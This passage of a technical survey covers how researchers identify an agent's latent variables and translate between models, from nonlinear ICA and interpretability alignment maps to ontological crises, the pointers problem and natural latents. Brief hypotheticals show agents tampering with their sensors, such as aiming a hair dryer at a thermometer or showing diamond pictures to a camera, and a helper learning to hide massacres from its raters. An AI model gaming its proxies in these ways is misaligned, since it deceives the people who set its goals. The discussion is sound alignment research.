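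If the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity returns for every distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen gave a general construction in 1999. For the two sensors it works as follows:

1. Replace each reading of the first sensor with its percentile among all that sensor's readings.
2. Replace each reading of the second sensor with its percentile among the readings that occur together with that value of the first.

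The two percentiles are independent, and anyone who has them can recover the original readings. They therefore qualify as hidden causes, although one of them is just the first sensor's reading on a new scale. Starting with the second sensor gives a different pair.

Extra assumptions can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and others later proved identifiability results for sources whose distributions change with something observable, such as the time of day, while the mixing stays the same. Suppose the sun's heat has variance 4 by day and 1 at night. At night c and d are independent, but by day their correlation is −0.6, so a model that always treats them as independent causes is wrong. Nonlinear mixing requires more varied conditions than this, but with enough of them, the sources are determined except for their order and a separate rescaling of each. Intervening on one source at a time can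 also help identify the sources. Researchers working on natural latents instead study when the latent variables of two models must be translatable into each other.

All of these assumptions need justification. The data can show that no pair of sources stays independent both by day and at night, but finding such a pair would not show that the real causes were independent.

### Any algorithm in any network

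The same freedom appears when researchers look for a model's variables inside a neural network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers may recombine the network's activity in any reversible way, they can find almost any model's variables there.

Their main example is a task with four inputs, in which the network must say whether "the first two are equal" has the same answer as "the last two are equal". One algorithm for it computes both equalities and then compares them. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher chooses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activity of a layer into an equally long list of new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to the variable "the first two are equal". The test then has four steps:

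1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to the activity each produces.
2. In the base's list, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source.
3. Undo φ and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

For example, if both equalities hold in the base and the first fails in the source, the output should change from "same" to "different". The share of correct outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. In practice, a researcher trains φ to maximize this accuracy.

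The theorem states that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some φ gives perfect accuracy, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
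- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Since each input produces distinct activity, φ can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from that activity and put it in the assigned coordinate. The spare coordinates record the earlier steps. After a replacement, undoing φ produces activity that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. The alignment map thus performs the algorithm's computation, much as a translation performed all the computation for Aaronson's waterfall. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

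Their experiments show that ordinary training can find a φ, so it does not have to be built by hand. In small networks trained on the equality task, linear alignment maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This difference vanished with nonlinear maps, so it did not establish where the network keeps its variables. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

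The more striking result came from language models, whose task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The algorithm under test uses one variable for the order in which the names appear. In the Pythia family, the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, and those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Untrained models cannot do the task at all, so the alignment succeeded even where the theorem's last assumption was false.

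Some results suggest how to tell good alignments from bad ones. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the data used to train φ. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalization to new cases should play a crucial role in judging alignments, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex φ may be. Their theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some information in other ways.

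### Responses to the dilemma

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also tie the question of which mappings to allow to generalization and prediction. They show that even a simple change of variables can alter what a system appears to compute. Take two circuits for the equality task, with each answer written as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- One computes B₁, whether the first two inputs are equal, and B₂, whether the last two are, and then compares B₁ with B₂.
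- The other computes D₁, whether the first two inputs are equal, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs.

No part of the second circuit holds the answer to "are the last two equal?", but that answer is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. Defining B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" therefore makes the second circuit match the first exactly. This change of variables is reversible, but it changes which interventions count as simple. Setting B₂ to 1 in the first circuit fixes one part at one value, while in the second it means rewiring D₂ to copy D₁. An observer can tell the circuits apart if they allow only interventions that fix a part at a value, but not if they allow rewiring.

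Some of the researchers who stated the dilemma have since found that limiting φ to linear maps does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which an alignment map joins two unrelated directions in a network's activity. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and pushing the activity along the other changes the output.

A simplified network that adds two-digit numbers shows how this works. Suppose it contains a quantity a, which is 1 when the units digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, but which nothing later in the network uses. It also contains a quantity b, which is normally 0 and raises the answer by 10 for each unit of b. Let φ replace a and b with u = a and v = b − a. The base input is 27 + 64, where a is 1, and the source is 18 + 11, where a is 0. Replacing u with its value from the source and undoing φ gives

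new b = v + new u = (0 − 1) + 0 = −1

The network's answer falls from 91 to 81, as it should if the carried 1 were removed. The test gives the right result for every other pair of inputs too. It therefore suggests that the network uses *a* to carry the 1, even though the network never uses *a*.

Sutter and colleagues found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that solves 99.1% of two-digit additions. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation located a "carry" variable in two dimensions of the model's activity. When they deleted those two dimensions, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, about as many as when they deleted two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also trained a map on a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which a masculine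 subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. That rule also appeared to control the output.

Researchers still dispute whether such alignments are always false. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that relied on directions with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately use such directions. Sutter and colleagues answer that joining two causally unrelated directions misdescribes the network, but their objection depends on the term "causally unrelated", which they define only informally.

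Two other papers state the limits of these tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two causal models may be aligned in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the detailed model each coarse variable is.

### What an agent can distinguish from inside

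An embedded agent can study the world only through its own sensors and actions, whereas a researcher can open up a network and intervene on any part of it. Ay and Löhr count two states of the world as equivalent for an agent if, for every sequence of actions, they lead to the same probabilities for everything its sensors will ever show. One of their examples has five states, a sensor that shows 0 or 1, and an agent that can only watch.

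| State | Sensor shows | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the world starts in state 1, the sensor's readings are like tosses of a fair coin. The world moves at random to state 2 or 3, and that state determines the second reading. Starting in state 4 or 5 also gives fair coin tosses, so the agent cannot distinguish states 1, 4 and 5. An outside observer who knows how the world works can distinguish state 1 from the other two, because it leads to different states.

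Because the agent's division is coarser, it may know only that the world is in state 1, 4 or 5. The true mechanism then does not determine how likely state 2 is to come next. The agent can solve this by imagining a different mechanism, for example one in which state 1 behaves like state 4 and is followed by state 4. Under this mechanism, the sensor's readings have the same probabilities as before.

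Ay and Löhr prove that a substitute of this kind exists whenever the set of world states is compact and the mechanisms are continuous. Both conditions always hold if there are finitely many states. The construction picks one state from each group that the agent cannot tell apart, and gives every state in the group the same probabilities for what comes next as the picked state. Any state in the group can be picked, and the choice can change how the world behaves. In the example, the world keeps returning to states 2 and 3 if state 1 is picked, but never goes back to them if state 4 is picked. An agent with unlimited observations could therefore have a perfect model of its readings and still be wrong about how the world produces them.

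### When a smallest equivalent model exists

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study when we can choose among models that an agent cannot tell apart by taking the smallest. They want to build efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents. They define the agent's interface as the probabilities of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions, and a world model as any process with hidden states that generates this interface.

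Suppose a heater has jammed, either on or off with equal probability, and a perfect sensor shows the result. Two models generate the same readings:

- In the two-state model, the heater is jammed on or jammed off from the start.
- In the three-state model, the heater starts out undecided, and the first reading settles at random whether it will be on or off from then on.

The usual way to shrink a model is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. It cannot shrink the three-state model, because the next reading is "warm" with probability 0.5, 1 or 0 depending on the state. Yet the two-state model is smaller, because the undecided state is redundant. Its predictions are the average of the other two states' predictions, and bisimulation removes only duplicate states, not states that are averages or other combinations of others. In general, two models of the same interface can differ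 even when neither can be shrunk by merging.

Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary model. They can always remove the redundancy if they let the probabilities of hidden states be negative, as long as the total is 1. For example, three hidden states could have probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, and an observer who could not distinguish the last two would see ordinary probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But nobody can simulate such a world state by state, or say what it would mean for the world to be in the third state.

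A unique smallest model does exist among predictive models, those whose current state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes contain. The three-state model is predictive, but the two-state model is not, because its state fixes every reading before the agent has seen any. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states turns every predictive model of an interface into the same one, apart from the names of the states. They call it the ε-transducer. Each of its states groups together all histories that give the same predictions for every future course of action. The jammed heater has three such groups: no readings yet, only warm readings, and only cold readings.

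This also applies to agents' beliefs. An agent that accepts the two-state model and updates by Bayes' rule starts with a probability of 0.5 that the heater is on, and moves to 1 or 0 after the first reading. These three possible beliefs correspond to the three states of the other model. Two ideal reasoners with the same interface may disagree about what produces their readings, but once each merges the beliefs that give the same predictions, their beliefs match one to one. The uniqueness covers only what the agent can predict, so it doesn't settle whether the heater had jammed before anyone looked.

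### Which differences matter

Two correspondences differ only in their labels if translating one into the other, actions included, changes no prediction. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in this way. The radiator and the sun can also be exchanged for c and d, as long as the actions are translated too. Closing a blind sets z₂ to a fixed value, say 0, so the readings become 2z₁ and z₁, which rise and fall together. In the other model, the same action changes both c and d. An agent that mistook it for do(c = 0) would expect readings of d/√2 and −d/√2, one rising as the other falls.

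Actions also rule out the reversed match, in which h = on stands for a heater that is off. If the circuit that carries out do(h = on) sends power to the heater, the action turns the heater on, but under the reversed match the model predicts that it turns the heater off. The reversed match fitted equally well only because the comparison left out the agent's wiring.

The two models of the jammed heater make the same predictions as long as the interface stays the same. If the agent gains a way to inspect the heater before the first reading, one model implies that it will find the heater already jammed and the other implies that it will not. Models that differ only in their labels under one set of sensors can therefore make different predictions under another. The choice of model can also matter for uses other than prediction. Rosas and colleagues show that only some models of an interface can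 be run backwards to trace how a bad outcome came about.

The accidental match is a more serious problem when the agent has goals. Suppose the agent wants t to be warm. Under the intended match it wants warm air, and under the accidental match it wants a sensor that reads "warm". Switching on the heater usually achieves both. But if the agent leaves the heater off and points a hair dryer at the sensor without heating the room, it achieves only the second goal. If it has no other sensor, its future readings may never reveal the difference, though anyone in the room would notice that the air is still cold.

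## Proofs about translation: when two models describe the same things

The person who notices that the air is still cold is also relying on a model. Every test of the agent's chain so far has compared it with a description of the room in five variables that someone chose. Nobody can compare a model directly with the world, because any account of the world is another model.

People can, however, compare two models. Suppose that f takes each state of the world to the state that describes it in model A, and g does the same for model B. If B never distinguishes two states of the world that A merges, some function φ takes the states of A to those of B, so that for every state w of the world

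g(w) = φ(f(w))

Someone who has both models can look for φ without knowing f or g. If no such function exists, either B contains distinctions that A lacks or at least one of the models is wrong. Translation goes from the more detailed model to the coarser one, for example from the five-variable description of the heated room to one that leaves out the window.

Finding a translation is weaker evidence, because two models can share a mistake. Two chemists who both thought heat was a fluid could have translated each other's theories perfectly.

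### De Blanc's corridor

A model's ontology is the set of things and variables it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology after its goal was defined in the old one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

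An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its observations, as AIXI's does, because the observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

He works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. Both must use the same actions and observations.

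The translation φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to be as close to an isomorphism as possible, because he reasons that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other. He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.

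With good maps, either model can simulate the other. Starting from a new state, the agent applies φ, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and returns to the new model with φ⁻¹. The result should match the new model's own prediction, much as the two routes must agree in causal abstraction. To measure how far they disagree, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q), the average penalty for predicting with Q when P is correct, summed over starting states. He chooses the two maps to minimise

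Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The terms with T compare predictions about movement, and the terms with A compare predictions about observations. (The observation terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because those in his printed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.)

In his worked case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

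| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives cell 5 a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect.

The translation works less well in the middle. In the new model, an agent that moves right from cell 2 arrives in cell 3. Predicted through the old model, the same move goes from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ translates as new cell 3 with probability 0.28 and new cell 4 with probability 0.72. De Blanc's remark that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state is true of the ends, but an agent that starts in the middle cell returns to it with probability only 0.28.

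Symmetry is a problem for this method too. If both corridors were rings of four identical cells, four translations would have zero error, and an agent that wanted to be in a particular cell could not tell which cell in the new model corresponded to it. The agent's memory of where it started might identify the right cell, but the formula doesn't use that memory.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally practical for large models. The method does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that replaces its sensors.

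### Ghosts and caloric

Both of de Blanc's corridors have a right end, but in *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers goals that may have no counterpart in the world. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what anyone could do to help.

According to Wentworth, people mostly care about latent variables in their models, such as trees, cars and other people, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. They can also care about things they will never find out, such as whether a stranger is happy. So their values concern the actual state of the world but are expressed in the variables of a model that may be wrong. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

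The problem matters to anyone who wants to help a person whose model is worse than their own. The helper will make bad predictions using that person's model, but the person's values may be undefined in the helper's model. Asking the person to rank possible worlds does not avoid the difficulty. Someone who ranks worlds from photographs will probably miss a massacre that the photographs do not show, so a helper who learns from the rankings may learn to hide massacres.

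Wentworth doubts that every latent variable has a counterpart, but he thinks that "tree" does. Trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one gives information about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this.

Caloric, the fluid that many scientists once identified with heat, falls between trees and ghosts. When hot and cold water mix, the theory implies that the caloric leaving the hot water enters the cold. Energy does this, so "caloric" seems to translate as "heat energy". But in Sadi Carnot's theory of steam engines, caloric passes through an ideal engine undiminished. Such an engine turns part of the heat energy into work, and the quantity that passes through undiminished is thermodynamic entropy, which increases when hot and cold water mix. An agent that wanted as much caloric as possible in a room could translate "caloric" as heat energy or as entropy,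 and each translation preserves predictions that the other breaks.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a formal way to define values over latent variables. A designer first writes a deliberately vague model, which assigns a value r(s) to each state s but only partly specifies how states change. Each detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map ι from its states to those of the vague model, and the map must respect the vague model's rules. The value of a detailed state z is then r(ι(z)), so the goal is defined under every hypothesis. But the vague model never changes, so if it contains caloric and its rules don't fit the real world, the agent can never consider the true hypothesis.

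### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses a version of the problem in which the goal seems easy to define. The task is to specify an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties. The designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find carbon in the agent's model.

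AIXI illustrates the second difficulty. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its observations, and only their outputs have a known meaning. One of these programs might contain an accurate simulation of every atom, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in that simulation. If the designers instead reward AIXI for seeing diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

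Suppose the designers therefore allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, so that a program can count the diamonds directly. In a quantum universe, all these hypotheses are false. According to Arbital, the simplest one that fits the data would probably be that an enormous computer built from classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer.

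The designers would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and to adjust its goal. Even then, the old goal leaves some cases open, such as whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Under de Blanc's formula, the answer would depend on which choice preserved more predictions. Arbital treats the question as partly one of value, like how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all human mental abilities.

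One of its suggestions is to search each new model for something that fits a description, such as things bonded to four similar things. Such a search can find an accidental match, as in the heated room. Each atom in a silicon crystal is also bonded to four atoms of its own kind, so the description has to include more about carbon.

A commenter on the page objected that the problem arises only because diamonds are defined by hand. According to the commenter, an agent that learned what a word refers to from its perceptions could use the same method again when its theory of physics changes. The commenter still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. The objection depends on the learning method picking out the same thing under both theories, and the commenter gives no conditions under which that must happen.

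### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that gives such conditions. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. They agree on this division of what they observe and on the probability of each combination of values, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Alice wants to be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses.

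A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observable is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone takes two cards of the same colour, either both red or both blue, writes an independently chosen number on each, and seals them in separate envelopes. The colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either card, and once you know it, the number on one card gives no information about the number on the other.

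Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it must then be a function of Bob's:

1. Fix any value of Λ_B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ_A.
3. If Λ_A could still take some value with a probability p between 0 and 1, then f₁(X₁) would have that value while f₂(X₂) did not with probability p(1 − p). This is impossible, since they are equal.
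4. So each value of Λ_B leaves only one possible value of Λ_A.

No weaker condition on Alice's latent gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

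The proof uses redundancy for Alice's latent and mediation for Bob's. It doesn't use mediation for Alice's latent, but without that condition her latent could be constant, and the guarantee would be empty because a constant is a function of anything. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels. This result does not help with the radiator and the sun, whose heat could be remixed into other hidden causes, because neither sensor alone determines how much heat comes from each source.

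Real cases are rarely exact. In the approximate version, ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ_B is known, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ_A that remains after seeing only one of them. Both are in bits. The uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The heated room shows how much the choice of observables matters. Suppose the room is warm half the time and has two sensors, each with an independent error of 0.1. Someone who sees one sensor still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the room, out of a possible 1. Even if Bob's latent mediates exactly, the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. With two groups of nine such sensors, each group leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls to about 0.01. Pointing a hair dryer at one sensor then changes at most one of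 the nine readings in its group, and the majority usually still matches the air temperature.

### A coin tossed many times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches.

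Let Alice's latent be the majority in the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. This is roughly what we should expect, because the bias can be estimated from 1,000 tosses to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of 0.06 and leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

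The majority is easy to translate partly because it leaves so much out, and it is not a natural latent. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but knowing only that heads were in the majority does not tell anyone this. A standard approximation puts the information that the two batches share at 3.9 bits, so other latents can be compared in the same way:

| Latent | Information the batches still share | Uncertainty after seeing only the second batch |
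|---|---|---|
| Majority in the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Share of heads in the first batch, rounded down to a tenth | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Complete sequence of the first batch | 0 bits | about 720 bits |

The complete sequence satisfies mediation but fails redundancy badly. If Alice used it as her latent and Bob used the bias, Bob could not work out the order of her heads and tails.

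Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, because the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. The two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so they have to be rounded. Coarse rounding leaves some of the information the batches share unexplained, but fine rounding makes the latent harder to recover from one batch. Longer batches do not remove this trade-off, because they give more precise estimates of the bias and so share more information.

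### How many concepts qualify

A natural latent doesn't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two observables are otherwise independent. A participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math* remarks that probabilities of zero are crucial here. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, however rarely, only a latent that never varies is exactly redundant. In the envelope example, the colour would not be an exact natural latent if even one pair in a million were mismatched.

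The case for everyday concepts therefore depends on approximation. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate, because any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends the idea to dogs. Each of several random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like, and these general properties are approximately natural across the sets.

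This example starts with animals that someone has already classified as dogs. A commenter on the essay raised this circularity and thought it hard to avoid completely, since people need some of their own concepts to understand a world they cannot see directly. The commenter preferred the example of thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat and developed its concepts later.

Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find structures in neural networks that people can interpret. These observations support the idea that minds converge, but they do not measure mediation or redundancy, so the shared concepts may not be natural latents.

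Even a latent variable that many models share may be only a convenient summary. In 1984 the statistician Brian Everitt complained that researchers name a latent variable and then treat it as something real (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). He argued that latent variables never contain more than the observed variables do. "Verbal ability", for example, is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

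Natural latents fit Everitt's description because redundancy makes them functions of the observables, but many of the values in the pointers problem don't fit it. For example, a smiling person may be miserable, and a photograph of their face wouldn't show it. Alice and Bob's "observables" can include things that neither of them will ever see, as long as their models give those things the same probabilities. A stranger's happiness could therefore be a natural latent if it left clear traces in several separate parts of the stranger's life. Without such traces, the theorem gives no guarantee.

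### When predictions almost agree

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to give exactly the same probabilities to what they observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near agreement may not be enough. Let X₁ be a million random bits sent through a channel, and X₂ the million bits that come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken and produces random bits unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

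For Alice, the message is an almost perfect natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two strings are almost independent, so a latent that contains no information is just as good. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet their latents differ by a million bits. With longer messages and suitable probabilities, the difference between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence. Therefore, no general bound can guarantee that agents with a small divergence have similar natural latents.

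Several readers thought this might be the right result. A short report of a decisive experiment can justifiably change how a scientist divides up a whole subject, so a little evidence should sometimes lead to very different latents. One reader added that a realistic agent would probably keep the working channel and the broken channel as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. If Alice and Bob both did this, they would have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applied.

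Another proposal is to measure closeness differently, because Alice's and Bob's predictions are similar only in the sense that 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view. In a single use of the channel, Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob expects it not to. One reader suggested a measure that takes interventions into account, since agents use their concepts to control the world as well as to predict it.

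*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also gives a partial fix. Alice and Bob can each build a latent by drawing a new value for every observable from its distribution given the others. They still disagree about which values of this latent are likely, but in the example they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A later addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound weakens as the number of observables grows, so it is most useful when the agents compare only a few parts of the world at a time.

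## Proofs from behaviour: when competence requires a matching model

Translating between Alice's and Bob's models requires access to both, but often an observer can see only what an agent does. If the agent keeps a room warm in all weathers, for example, the observer may want to know whether this success guarantees that something inside the agent corresponds to the room. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such an internal model, because an agent that keeps sensing its surroundings can use the world as its own best model. Several theorems seem to prove the opposite, but they define success and "model" in very different ways.

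### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems is known by the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from the theorem that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

They consider a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it keeps the entropy of Z as low as possible, making the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, a room might be at 10 °C in cold weather and 20 °C in mild weather, with a heater that adds 10 degrees. A regulator that runs the heater only in cold weather keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

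The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another. It could cause the more common outcome a little more often and the other a little less. Outcomes would then be more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal after all. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
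2. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always take the same one without affecting its success. "Simplest" means that it does so.

In the example, h takes cold weather to "on" and mild weather to "off", so an observer could work out the weather from the heater. But a function may also give the same output for every state. Suppose a stronger heater brings the room to exactly 20 °C in any weather, while without it the room is at 5 °C or 15 °C. The best policy is then to leave the heater always on. This policy is still a function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to the theorem for this reason. The summary of the 1970 paper claims an isomorphism, but a constant policy is not one.

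Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a machine that held the room at a steady 0 °C would do as well as one that held it at 20 °C. The proof also lets the regulator respond to S directly, so it never has to infer the system's state. Conant and Ashby thought that advanced regulators detect the causes of trouble early. If someone blows ice-cold air past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold, whereas an ordinary thermostat responds only after the room has cooled.

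Conant and Ashby knew that their conclusion depended on their definitions. They remarked that there are so many kinds of isomorphism that one might seem able, by adjusting the definition, to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title.

### When memory has to hold a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that Conant and Ashby's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematical paper. He looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. His agent first receives data X about the state S and keeps a summary M, but not X itself. It then receives data Y, which determines its task, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given M and Y.

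Suppose the agent uses the morning's readings to assign a probability of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 to the room being warm in the evening. If its only task is to decide whether to bring a coat, which is worthwhile when that probability is below 0.5, it needs to remember only whether the probability was 0.2. But suppose on some evenings it must instead decide whether to bring in a plant, which is safe only if the probability is above 0.75. It doesn't know in the morning which task it will have, so it must remember which of the three probabilities it assigned.

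For the general result, Wentworth assumes that whenever two values of X lead to different probabilities P(S | X), the best action differs in at least one task. He also assumes that the agent performs optimally and stores as little information as possible. Then M must differ whenever P(S | X) differs, because otherwise the agent would choose badly in some task. M must also be the same whenever P(S | X) is the same, because a distinction that never affects a choice wastes memory. M is therefore isomorphic to the agent's probabilities for S.

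The isomorphism concerns only which cases the memory distinguishes, so an agent that stores "a", "b" or "c" in the morning instead of a number can still handle the coat and the plant perfectly. An observer could tell from its choices that "b" stands for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75, but not that it stands for 0.6. The assumption about memory also matters, because an agent with space to spare could store the raw readings and leave the calculation until evening. Its memory would then hold a recording rather than a model.

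### The internal model principle

The internal model principle in control engineering is a more precise theorem about what a controller must contain. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in 1976. If a controller completely removes the effect of a lasting disturbance, and continues to do so when the rest of the system changes slightly, then it must receive the error as feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

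For example, let x be the difference between the room's temperature and the target. Each minute the room loses half of that difference, the controller adds u degrees, and a steady draught removes d:

next x = ½x + u − d

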